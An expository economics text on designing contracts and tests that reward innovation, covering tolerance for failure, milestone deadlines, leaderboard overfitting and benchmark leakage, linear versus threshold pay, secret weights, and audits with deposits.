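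The company will explore only if it believes that the foundation will still pay for the second round on the agreed terms. If each round had a separate contract, a bonus for first-round success would encourage the company to use the known method, and a bonus for failure would encourage it to idle. At the costs in the example, no pair of one-round contracts can get the company to explore. One-round contracts are enough for a payer who wants only the known method.

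An informal promise to tolerate failure may not be enough. Manso describes a group of Bank of America branches that tested new services, with a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to win over the rest of the bank, which would not accept them if they failed too often.

A threat to end the project after a first failure discourages both idling and exploring. In the example, the company is mainly tempted to idle, so the threat lowers the bonus needed for two successes from $5.29 million to $5.04 million. The foundation saves $0.83 million on average, including the bonus for a late success, but this is too little to justify giving up a 30% chance of a success worth $10 million. If the new method were much more expensive, the company would mainly be tempted to use the known method. The threat would then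 make exploring harder to encourage, and the foundation might do better to promise to continue even when starting again with another company looked more profitable.

### Testing tolerance for failure

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas in experiments with 379 people, most of whom ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. These participants chose the stand's location and the lemonade's recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a fairly good strategy for the business district. The best location was near the school, but selling there required a very different drink at a much lower price, so anyone who moved there was likely to lose money at first.

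| Pay | People | Share of early choices away from the business district | Ended at the best location | Average profit per period, in the game's currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 47 | 82% | 80% | 111 |
| A fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 46 | 51% | 40% | 96 |

People with a share of all the profits tended to adjust the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored more but took less care, spending 24 seconds on each decision compared with about 30 in the other two groups. The people who earned nothing for the first ten periods still worked harder than those on a fixed wage, presumably because what they learned would earn them money later.

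Two other groups had the delayed profit share, but the game ended halfway for anyone who had earned less than a set amount. Among people whose games continued, only 45% of those without severance pay finished at the best location, compared with 65% of those promised it. These figures exclude people whose games ended early, 18% of the group without severance and 27% of the group with it. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after ten periods, the threat of termination still reduced success, but the benefit of severance was no longer statistically significant. People could also meet the target by staying in the business district, and a target that this strategy could not meet might have pushed them to explore.

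Delayed pay might also have worked as a hint that there was something to find. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 more people both profit-sharing schemes and had each roll a die to decide which one applied. The difference remained. Of those on delayed pay, 69% ended near the school, compared with 39% of the others.

A smaller experiment used a gold-prospecting game closely based on Manso's model, with known odds. When an unexplored mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of 30 people tried it first under delayed pay, compared with 9 under ordinary profit sharing. When the chance was only 5%, delayed pay led 17 of the 30 to stay at home in the first period, and their employer would have earned less than with ordinary profit sharing. A payer should therefore delay pay only if it thinks the new approach is worth trying.

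In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied real scientific careers instead of an hour of simulated lemonade sales. They compared biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute appoints scientists for five years, reviews their first term leniently and reduces support gradually if it does not renew them. The NIH grants paid for specified projects and were harder to renew after a failure.

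Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and roughly doubled the number in the top 1% by citations. The Howard Hughes scientists also published more flops, meaning papers cited less than any of their earlier ones. We would expect more hits and more flops if they were exploring.

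But weighting can correct only for recorded differences. The institute's judges may have recognised promise that publications and prizes did not show. Its scientists also received prestige, generous funding and the freedom to change projects, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from tolerance for failure. The lemonade experiment isolates the effect of the payment scheme, but its stakes are trivial. Because the two studies have different weaknesses and their results agree, together they make the general finding more credible than either does alone.

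### Deadlines when only the agent sees progress

Even a patient funder eventually has to stop a project that is making no progress, which is difficult if only the scientists know how much progress they have made. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) considers a project in which an agent needs two breakthroughs. Only the agent sees the first, and nobody else can verify it. Everyone can see the second, which completes the project. The agent can also secretly spend the funder's money on something else.

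With one deadline for the whole project, a team that has made no progress gives up before the end. Suppose the project needs two breakthroughs, and each takes a year on average. With six months left, a team with one breakthrough has a 39% chance of finishing, while a team with none has a 9% chance. With one month left, the chances are 8% and 0.3%, and the team with none is better off diverting the remaining money. The foundation would like to stop such a team sooner, but if it asks about progress and dismisses every team that reports none, every team will report a breakthrough.

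Under Green and Taylor's best contract, the foundation funds the team without asking for reports until a soft deadline. If the team then reports the first breakthrough, it gets a fixed extension to make the second. If it reports no progress, it goes on probation, during which the foundation may end the project at random, with the same probability each week. A team that reports a breakthrough during probation gets the same extension. The foundation pays a reward only for a finished project, and the reward shrinks over time.

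The contract removes the incentive to lie about progress. A team that never makes progress can expect probation to last exactly as long as the extension, so it gains nothing by lying if it only wants to divert money. A team that has made progress reports it because it prefers a guaranteed extension to the risk of closure.

Suppose the finished project is worth ten times the cost of funding one stage of average length. The extension should be about 16 months by Green and Taylor's formula. A team that has made the first breakthrough has a 73% chance of finishing in that time. A team on probation has a 57% chance of making the first breakthrough before the foundation ends the project, so probation saves many projects that a strict deadline would end.

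Funding agencies do not openly draw lots to decide which projects to end. Green and Taylor point out that agencies' rules are often vague about what happens when a progress report is late, and suggest that these deadlines are soft in practice. But the vagueness may just leave officials room to use their judgement. The more useful lesson is that a milestone contract can use an unverifiable report to determine how much longer funding lasts, even though paying a bonus for the report would be unsafe.

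### Why learning makes effort more expensive

Green and Taylor assume that the project is sure to succeed eventually if the agent keeps working. In most research, a long run of failures is also evidence that the idea is wrong. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, show how this changes the bonuses. In their model, a good project succeeds with probability λ in each period of work, and a bad one never does. Let βt be the probability that the project is good after the agent has worked for t − 1 periods without success. If work costs c per period and the contract lasts T periods, the bonus for success in the last period is

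bT = c / (βTλ),

and each earlier bonus is

bt = (1 − δ)c / (βtλ) + δbt+1,

where δ is the value today of a dollar in the next period. Halac and colleagues derive these bonuses for the less able of two kinds of agent, when the payer cannot tell them apart.

Suppose a compound has a 60% chance of working, a working compound has a 40% chance of succeeding each year, and a year's work costs $1 million. The bonuses are in millions of dollars.

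| Year | Chance that the compound works | Bonus that just covers the year's work | Bonus needed without discounting | Bonus needed if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4.17 | 7.13 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 47% | 5.28 | 7.13 | 6.94 |
| 3 | 35% | 7.13 | 7.13 | 7.13 |

The foundation has to raise the earlier bonuses above the amounts in the third column to stop the company from putting off work. A company that idled through the first year would have learned nothing and would still give the compound a 60% chance. With the third-column bonuses, it would expect $1.27 million in pay for $1 million of work in the second year, while a company that had worked and failed in the first year would only break even.

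This makes a long search expensive if the company has no money to pay a fee in advance. Without discounting, the expected payment is $2.03 million for a two-year contract and $3.35 million for a three-year contract. The third year raises the chance of success by 8.6 percentage points. It adds $1.33 million to the expected payment, although the expected cost of the extra work is only $0.62 million. The extra work is worthwhile if a success is worth more than $7.13 million, but the foundation gains from paying for it only if a success is worth more than about $15.4 million. A foundation that valued success at $9 million would therefore stop after two years, even though the third year of work would be worth its cost.

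Halac and colleagues allow the payer to charge a fee, so hidden effort alone does no harm in their model. Early stopping arises because the agent also knows its own ability. An able agent can profit by taking the contract meant for a less able one, since it is more likely to succeed and collect the bonuses. The payer makes this less attractive by shortening the less able agent's contract. A better pool of agents can produce fewer innovations, because the payer then cuts the less able agents' projects even shorter.

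### Good news that the agent can hide

Scientists often learn that a compound is promising well before it passes a trial. An employer who knew this could lower the bonus, because a confident scientist needs less money to keep working. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, Li (2026) asks whether the employer should do so when the scientist can keep the finding secret.

In Li's example, a period of work costs $1 million and the compound has a 75% chance of being promising. Work has a 50% chance of success on a promising compound and a 10% chance on any other. Each period of work on a promising compound also has a 10% chance of producing a finding that proves the compound is promising. The table shows the best bonuses for success, in millions of dollars.

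| Contract | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings are public, none so far | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | Work stops |
| Findings are public, after a finding | n/a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Findings are private | 3.57 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 2 |

When findings are public, the employer cuts the bonus after a finding to $2 million, which just covers the cost of work that succeeds half the time. If findings were private, a scientist with a finding in the first period would hide it, because reporting it would gain him nothing. By hiding it and working for the higher bonus in the next two periods, he could expect to gain $1.26 million.

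The employer could persuade the scientist to report a finding by paying him as much as he would earn by keeping quiet, but then the report would save no money. Li proves that the employer loses nothing by ignoring reports and announcing at the start how much a success will earn in each period. After the third period, the bonus falls to $2 million, so a scientist without a finding stops working, while one with a finding continues until he succeeds. The employer can therefore make the length of the work depend on the finding without asking about it.

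The bonus for success has to rise over the first three periods because the scientist also works in the hope of a finding, which is worth less to him the later it comes. A finding in the first period is worth $1.23 million to him, since he can then work for two more periods at high bonuses with good odds. A finding in the second period is worth $0.84 million, and one in the third is worth nothing.

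This result does not depend on the risk of faking, which is the main danger when an agent can invent successes. A scientist who falsely claimed a finding would only qualify for the lower bonus. The best contract is therefore the same even if every finding comes with unforgeable proof, which would not stop a scientist from hiding a finding.

Li compares this contract with NIH grants, which usually set the amount for each year in advance and use annual progress reports to decide whether to continue. The resemblance is only partial, because scientists in the model bear the cost of their own work and stop when it no longer seems worthwhile. A laboratory on an NIH grant has its costs covered and loses its income if it stops, so it has a reason to continue even without promising results. This is closer to the problem Green and Taylor study, where the agent benefits from continued funding and the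 payer does need reports.

The result also relies on success being public. If the scientist could also hide a success, a rising bonus would encourage him to delay announcing it, and Li finds conditions under which the bonuses should never rise. If a finding is only suggestive, the scientist continues to learn after it, and the best contract is harder to determine. Announcing the bonuses in advance is still close to the best the employer can do when findings are nearly conclusive.

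### How long to wait for better evidence

In Manso's example, the foundation waits for a second result because an early success is 0.81 times as likely from an explorer as from a company using the known method, while two successes are 1.46 times as likely. The example assumes that neither side loses anything by waiting. In practice, a small company usually needs money sooner than a foundation does, so a later payment has to be larger to give the company the same reason to work.

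Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) study this trade-off in *Only Time Will Tell*. In their model, evidence about an agent's work accumulates over time, and the payer chooses when to pay. The agent is less patient than the payer. As in the earlier case of an agent with no money to lose, the payer rewards only the results with the highest likelihood ratio. The payer should wait as long as better evidence saves more than the agent's impatience costs.

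The earlier formula for the expected cost of a bonus shows how this works. Suppose effort costs the company $1 million, the foundation does not discount future money, and the company discounts it at a rate g a year. If the foundation pays after t years for a result with likelihood ratio ℓ, its expected cost in millions of dollars is

(1 + g)^t / (1 − 1/ℓ).

The table gives this cost for four possible payment dates, with hypothetical likelihood ratios.

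| Payment after | Likelihood ratio | Cost if g = 2% | Cost if g = 10% | Cost if g = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.60 |
| 3 years | 5 | 1.33 | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 years | 8 | 1.26 | 1.84 | 4.24 |
| 10 years | 20 | 1.28 | 2.73 | 14.51 |

A large company that can borrow cheaply should wait five years for its bonus, and one that discounts at 10% should wait three. A start-up whose investors demand 30% a year should get its bonus after one year, even though the evidence is poor. In all three cases, most of the benefit of waiting comes early. Once the likelihood ratio is high, the foundation is paying little more than the cost of the effort, so better evidence can save it very little.

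Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp find that such a contract needs at most two payment dates. A long series of small milestone payments therefore needs another justification, such as a company's need for cash to run the next trial. The foundation could instead pay for the trial directly and keep the bonus for later. It should also bar the company from selling its right to the bonus, because a company that had sold it would have its money whether or not the compound worked, and would have no further reason to do the research.

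## Designing the measurement

Waiting for better evidence delays payment, which is a problem when the company needs money soon. A payer can also improve the evidence by changing the test, for example by limiting how often the company may take it or checking the records behind a passing result.

### Repeated tries

Suppose the foundation wants a program that predicts from a lung scan whether a patient will get worse within a year. It tests each program on 1,000 scans, half of them from patients who got worse, so a program that guesses is right 50% of the time. The foundation pays a bonus for a score of 53% or more. A program that guesses passes 2.9% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 54% passes 74% of the time. The more accurate program is about 25 times as likely to pass (the likelihood ratio), so a pass is strong evidence of a real improvement.

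If each company may enter 100 different programs and only its best score counts, a company whose programs all guess will pass about 95% of the time. A company with real improvements passes almost every time, so the ratio of the two pass rates falls to about 1.06. For a company with no money to lose, the expected cost of a bonus large enough to make $1 million of real work worthwhile rises from $1.04 million to about $19 million.

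The foundation could raise the bar to 55.4%. A company that guessed 100 times would again pass 2.9% of the time, but a single program with 54% accuracy would pass only 18% of the time. A longer test works better. With about 3,300 scans, the foundation could keep the bar at 53%, and the guessing company would still pass 2.9% of the time, while the 54% program would pass 87% of the time.

These calculations assume that the company does not learn from its scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which a company does. The company submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and then answers each question by a majority vote among them. The sets it keeps are right, by chance, on slightly more than half of the questions on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. The table shows what this attack would do in the lung-scan test.

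| Random entries | Best single entry, on average | Majority vote | Same method on new scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

After 100 entries, the vote would usually clear even the higher bar. It reflects only what the company has learned about the answers from its scores, not medical knowledge.

### Hold-out tests

The simplest remedy is to base payment on data the company has never been scored on. The company picks its best program however it likes, and the foundation runs that program once on 1,000 new scans. The pass rate for a guessing program returns to 2.9%, and the likelihood ratio to 25. But the foundation has to collect a second set of scans, and a good program still has a 26% chance of failing its only attempt.

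Netflix used a hold-out test in 2006, when it offered $1 million for predictions of customers' film ratings that were at least 10% more accurate than its own. The rules, reproduced in Jsoftware (2006), also required the winner to publish its method. Teams had to predict about 2.8 million ratings and could upload their predictions once a day, according to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. Netflix split these ratings at random into two halves. It told each team its score on one half, the quiz set, and used the other half, the test set, to decide the prize. Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize* notes that only the judges knew which ratings were in which half.

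In July 2009, two teams submitted their final entries for the Netflix Prize within twenty minutes of each other. The Ensemble had a smaller error on the quiz set, 0.8553 stars against 0.8554 for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. On the test set, both teams had an error of 0.8567 to four decimal places. Netflix gave the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos because it had submitted first.

The test set was safe because Netflix did not report scores on it during the contest. The secrecy of the split mattered less, since Blum and Hardt's attack inflates the public score even if the attacker does not know which answers count towards it. The size of the quiz set also made the public score harder to inflate. On a yes-or-no test with 1.4 million questions, 1,000 rounds of the voting attack would raise a guesser's score only from 50% to 50.6%.

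#### Making public scores safer

Contestants still want to know how they are doing. Blum and Hardt's Ladder shows them a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so they learn very little from most random entries. With k entries and n test questions, the error in an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n), while the Ladder's error grows no faster than ((log k)/n)^⅓. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only 1.26.

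Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated contest with 4,000 public answers. The ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder stayed close to the truth. They also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of 1,785 real entries to a photo-quality contest on the competition site Kaggle. The rankings changed very little, because the contestants had hardly overfitted, or tuned their programs to the quirks of the public data. They suggest that people who use the scores only to check whether their latest program is clearly better already behave much as the Ladder would make them.

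A contestant can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, since it starts afresh for each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A contract with a known company avoids this problem if it counts entries from all the company's subsidiaries and partners together.

#### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

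Public scores in contests can be misleading. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a Kaggle entry that scored 0.856 on the public data and 0.832 on the hidden data. Another entry had a middling public score but scored 0.860 on the hidden data, so anyone choosing by public score would have picked the worse entry.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines a contest for AI agents that monitor industrial equipment. The public score came from 11 tasks and the hidden score from another 11. In the planning half of the contest, the average score fell from 54.0 in public to 42.7 on the hidden tasks. In the execution half, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13 across 13 teams, which is indistinguishable from zero. Overfitting may not explain all of this, because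 the hidden tasks involved new kinds of equipment. The organisers gave the public score twice as much weight as the hidden one in the final ranking. They also mistakenly recorded one component from 0 to 1 and the others from 0 to 100, and correcting this would have swapped first and second place.

Contestants can overfit even a hidden test set if they receive enough scores from it. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on visual puzzles, acknowledged that about 10,000 submissions had created a risk of overfitting to its 100 private tasks. In 2025 it used one hidden set for the public standings and another for the prizes. The grand prize required a score of 85%, but the best of 1,455 teams reached 24%, so ARC Prize did not award it.

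A company can also try many versions in private and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes, before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, so a company that could publish only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, but the experiment does not depend on their motives. They recommend that the site publish every score. A milestone contract could similarly require the company to register every trial before it starts.

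All of this fails if the hidden questions leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four AI models on 20 public benchmarks and found that some could recite other test questions and answers that they had not been shown during the test. When the researchers marked every recited question wrong, the leading model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. This correction is harsh, since the model might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway.

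The replacement for a leaked test can have its own flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a newer coding test because the old one was contaminated, but OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the newer test's tasks were broken. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, was designed with leaks in mind. It has a published part, a secret part for scoring, and 672 questions held in reserve in case the secret part leaks. A model that does much better on the published part than on the secret one has probably trained on the published questions.

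### Thresholds or proportional pay

A hold-out test makes a pass better evidence of innovation, but a threshold can still distort an agent's work. Holmström describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, if she is far below the target or has already reached it, she may delay sales to get a head start on the next one. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, cite studies by Paul Oyer and Ian Larkin in which salespeople whose pay rose steeply at high sales bunched their sales.

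Research contracts can create the same problem. Suppose the foundation pays a bonus for six successful experiments in a year. A company with six successes by the end of August has no further reason to work. A company with only one success by then can reach at most five if it runs one experiment a month, so it has no reason to continue either. If the foundation paid a fixed amount for each success, both would have the same reason to continue.

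Holmström and Milgrom proved this idea formally in 1987. In their model, an agent makes either one sale or none in each period and can adjust its effort after seeing the results so far. The best contract pays the same bonus for every sale, so total pay rises linearly with total sales. The proof assumes that the agent's dislike of risk does not change as it earns more, and that effort costs it money rather than comfort. Holmström explains that letting the agent adjust its effort also removes the strange punishments in Mirrlees's example. They were tuned to an agent that chose its effort once, and would work poorly on one that could respond to its results.

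#### Agents who gamble

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels consider an agent who sees a preliminary result and can then gamble with it, adding risk at no cost without changing the average result. For example, a chief executive who expects to miss an earnings target may cut maintenance, which raises this quarter's earnings but adds a small chance of disaster.

Suppose a compound's final score must lie between 0 and 10. An idle company has an average preliminary score of 4, and a hard-working one has an average of 6. The foundation pays a bonus only for a score of 10, which a hard-working company is at first ten times as likely to get as an idle one. If hard work costs the company $1 million, the expected cost of the bonus is $1.1 million.

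If the company can gamble, perhaps by switching to a riskier dose, it can turn a preliminary score of 4 into a 40% chance of 10 and a 60% chance of 0. It can turn a 6 into a 60% chance of 10. An idle company then reaches 10 in 40% of cases and a hard-working one in 60%, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 and the expected cost of the bonus rises to $3 million. The foundation could get the same effort for the same $3 million by paying $500,000 a point, which would give the company no reason to gamble.

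Barron and colleagues prove that if the agent does not mind risk, no contract does better than one in which pay rises linearly with output. They show that the same mathematics applies when the agent chooses when to record its output. Suppose a team completes 60 units of work a quarter and the payer offers a bonus for any quarter with at least 100. The team can earn the bonus by reporting nothing in one quarter and 120 units in the next.

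The worst score a gamble could produce determines how expensive the contract is. If a riskier dose could harm patients and bring the score down to −10, the foundation would have to pay for each point above −10 to discourage gambling. At $500,000 a point, a hard-working company would then earn $8 million on average instead of $3 million. A safety rule that excluded the most dangerous doses would therefore save the foundation money as well as protect patients.

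A foundation interested only in breakthroughs might want the company to gamble, since it would prefer a 40% chance of scoring 10 to a certain 4. Barron and colleagues find that pay should still rise in a straight line with the score. The company then earns the same on average from every such gamble, so it is willing to take whichever one the foundation prefers. If gambling is costly for the company, the foundation can let pay rise somewhat faster at high scores without causing the company to gamble.

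#### When the payer does not know the agent's options

Barron and colleagues compare their result with one that Gabriel Carroll published in 2015. In Carroll's model, the payer knows only some of the things the agent could do, and the contract with the best worst-case guarantee for the payer is again linear.

Suppose the foundation knows of one research method, which costs the company $25 million and is equally likely to produce a drug worth $50 million or $150 million. If the foundation offers the company half of the drug's value, the company can expect to earn $25 million after costs. It will switch to another method only if it expects to earn at least that much, so its half of the value must average at least $25 million. The foundation gets the other half, so its share will also average at least $25 million, whichever method the company uses.

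If the foundation instead pays a single bonus for a drug worth $150 million, a bonus of about $87 million gives it the best guarantee. The company can then expect $18.5 million after costs from the known method. The company might discover a free method that has a 21% chance of producing a $150 million drug and otherwise produces nothing. This would earn the company about as much but leave the foundation only $13 million on average.

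#### Which assumption decides

These results conflict with the earlier case for thresholds. For an agent with no money to lose, the cheapest contract paid only for the results that gave the strongest evidence of effort, and *Delegated Classification* found that a threshold was often best. In those models the agent controls only how hard it works and the rest of the score is luck, so an idle agent rarely gets a very high score. An agent that can add risk or move output between periods can reach high scores without doing the work, so high scores are no longer strong evidence of effort.

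A threshold therefore suits a test that the payer runs itself, once, on data the agent has not seen. A company cannot increase the random error in a test on the foundation's 1,000 hidden scans. Proportional pay suits results that the agent can influence, such as those of a trial it designs and times itself. In the example above, proportional pay costs $3 million, whereas a threshold would cost $1.1 million if the company could not gamble. Proportional pay also requires a result that can vary by degree. A regulator's approval is all-or-nothing, so a payer that relies on it can only soften the threshold by adding smaller payments for earlier results.

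### Hiding the weights

A payer with two measures can also keep secret how much each one counts. Jeremy Bentham recommended something similar for civil service examinations in 1830, arguing that candidates would have to study everything if they did not know the questions in advance. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, contrast this secrecy with *U.S. News*, which published the formula for its law school rankings. Some schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test score, and others created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment rate.

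In one model, a payer needs two tasks done, and only the agent knows which is easier for it. If the payer pays a fixed rate on each measure and the agent knows the rates, the agent concentrates on the easier task. Offering a menu of such contracts does not solve the problem. But the payer can commit to choosing between two sets of rates by coin toss. An agent that dislikes risk will then work on both tasks to protect itself.

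Suppose a company can divide ten units of work between trial results and safety. Each unit produces one point on the trial measure or 0.9 points on the safety measure. If both measures pay $2 million a point, the company puts everything into the trial and earns $20 million. Now suppose a coin toss decides which measure pays $3 million a point and which pays $1 million, and the company must divide its work before it learns the result. Putting everything into the trial would earn it either $30 million or $10 million. If its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its pay, it does best to put 5.8 units into the trial and 4.2 into safety, which earns it either $21.2 million or $17.1 million.

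The company would value this uncertain pay about as much as a guaranteed $19 million, so the foundation would have to raise the rates to make the contract as attractive as before. A company that did not mind risk would ignore the coin toss, since a trial point would still be worth $2 million on average.

Ederer and colleagues prove that some published contract is better than secret rates if the payer knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the payer has little need for balance between them. Secret rates can be better when the agent only slightly prefers one task, because a little risk is then enough to balance its work. Randomness in pay usually only exposes the agent to more luck, but the coin toss also changes how the agent divides its work.

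The foundation should choose the rates before the work starts and leave them in a sealed envelope with a third party. Otherwise the company may suspect that the foundation chose them afterwards to reduce the payment, as Harrison suspected of the Board of Longitude. Unlike secret rates, a hold-out test does not rely on the company's dislike of risk, because memorised answers to old questions earn nothing on new ones.

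### Audits and deposits

A hidden test is hard to arrange when the company collects the data, as it does in most drug trials. When a fake is cheap and likely to pass, no bonus makes honesty pay, so the foundation has to make faking riskier. Suppose faking costs nothing and always succeeds unless an audit exposes it, which happens with probability q. A company that gets caught loses its bonus b and a deposit D. It can expect to gain (1 − q)b − qD from faking, so the audit deters it if

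qD ≥ (1 − q)b, or equivalently q ≥ b/(b + D).

With a bonus of $5 million and a deposit of $1 million, the foundation has to catch five fakes in six to make faking unprofitable. If the deposit rises to $5 million, it has to catch only half. Without a deposit, it has to catch them all, because a faker who is caught loses only the bonus and is no worse off than if it had never tried.

A large deposit allows fewer audits, but it ties up the company's money. The table assumes that an audit costs $1 million and always detects a fake. It also assumes that locking up a deposit for a year costs 7% of its value, because the company could have earned more with the money than the foundation does.

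| Deposit | Share of claims to audit | Average cost of audits | Cost of the deposit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $1.00 million | 0 | $1.00 million |
| $1 million | 83% | $0.83 million | $0.07 million | $0.90 million |
| $3 million | 63% | $0.63 million | $0.21 million | $0.84 million |
| $5 million | 50% | $0.50 million | $0.35 million | $0.85 million |
| $20 million | 20% | $0.20 million | $1.40 million | $1.60 million |

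A deposit of $3 million to $5 million is about right here. If an audit cost only $200,000, the foundation would do better to audit every claim and take no deposit.

Auditors make mistakes. If they detect only 60% of fakes, the deposit must be at least $3.3 million to deter faking, even if the foundation audits every claim. They may also falsely accuse honest companies. If this happens in 2% of audits of honest companies, a $5 million deposit and audits of half the claims would cost an honest company $100,000 on average. The foundation could cover this with a slightly higher bonus, or pay for a second audit before it keeps any company's deposit.

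Many small companies can't afford a deposit. The foundation can instead hold back part of what it owes them for earlier work until the audit is over. The prospect of losing profitable future contracts has a similar effect on companies that expect to win some.

The foundation also has to keep its promise to audit. If the threat works, every audit finds honest data, and the trustees may start to wonder why they are spending $500,000 on each one. If they stop the audits and companies find out, faking becomes profitable again. A contract can prevent this by having an outside auditor choose claims at random, at a rate fixed in advance.

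### How many grades to give

Detailed results cost money to process, so the payer also has to decide how finely to grade them. Li and Yang's *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) gives the example of a call centre whose software turns recorded conversations into ratings such as "satisfactory". In their model, each additional grade makes the system more expensive to run. The best system ranks every possible record by its likelihood ratio and divides the ranking at a few cutoffs, so two very different conversations get the same grade if they are equally good evidence of work.

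In one example, the records range from one that is 1.5 times as likely without work to one that is twice as likely with it, and the worker's satisfaction rises with the square root of pay. The table gives the average pay needed to get the worker to try, scaled so that this pay would be $24 million with unlimited detail.

| Number of grades | Average pay |
|---|---|
| 2 | $27 million |
| 3 | $25 million |
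| 4 | $24.5 million |
| Unlimited | $24 million |

With two grades, the payer rewards any record at least 1.2 times as likely with effort as without it. A third grade is worth adding if it costs less than $2 million, and a fourth if it costs less than $0.5 million. The payer therefore loses little by using only a few grades in this example, but could lose more if a few rare records were overwhelming evidence of effort. Li and Yang connect their result to studies of manufacturing, retail and health care, in which cheaper data processing led to finer grades.

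The payer should be careful about letting the agent choose the grades. In *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance*, Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones (2022) study an agent who chooses the measure before the payer offers a contract, and find that the agent can always get its best result with at most two grades. Suppose a foundation is paying a company for a project worth $100 million if it succeeds. The project always succeeds if the company does $20 million of work, and succeeds 20% of the time if the company does nothing. If the foundation can see whether the project succeeded, it pays $25 million for success and keeps $75 million.

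The company would do better with a vaguer measure. It could propose a test that gives a good grade to every success and to 69% of failures. An idle company would then get a good grade 75% of the time, so the foundation would have to pay $80 million to make working worthwhile. That leaves the foundation with $20 million, the same as it would expect if it paid nothing and the company did no work. Because the company still does the work, the vaguer test transfers $55 million from the foundation to the company without wasting anything.

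Grades can also be designed with faking in mind. In the earlier example of a regulator that wanted only compounds with at least 10 real points, approval was worth $50 million and a fake point cost $2 million. If no compound could plausibly show more than 25 points, the regulator could make its test falsification-proof by approving compounds at random, with a probability that rises by 4 percentage points for each point of improvement. One fake point would then add $2 million to the expected value of approval, the same amount it costs, so no company would gain by faking. But the regulator would approve a compound with 20 real points only 80% of the time.

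The regulator can do better with the kind of test that Perez-Richet and Skreta recommend. It allows some falsification and gives compounds below the real standard some chance of approval, so that their owners have no reason to fake their way to the official bar. In the example, the regulator would approve any compound that showed 25 points, reject those that showed between 10 and 25, and approve a random 20% of those below 10. A company with 20 real points would spend $10 million to fake the other five and be sure of approval. A company with five real points would have to spend $40 million to reach the bar, which would leave it with $10 million, the same amount it can expect from its 20% chance of approval if it reports honestly. The regulator now approves every compound that meets its standard, but still approves some that do not.
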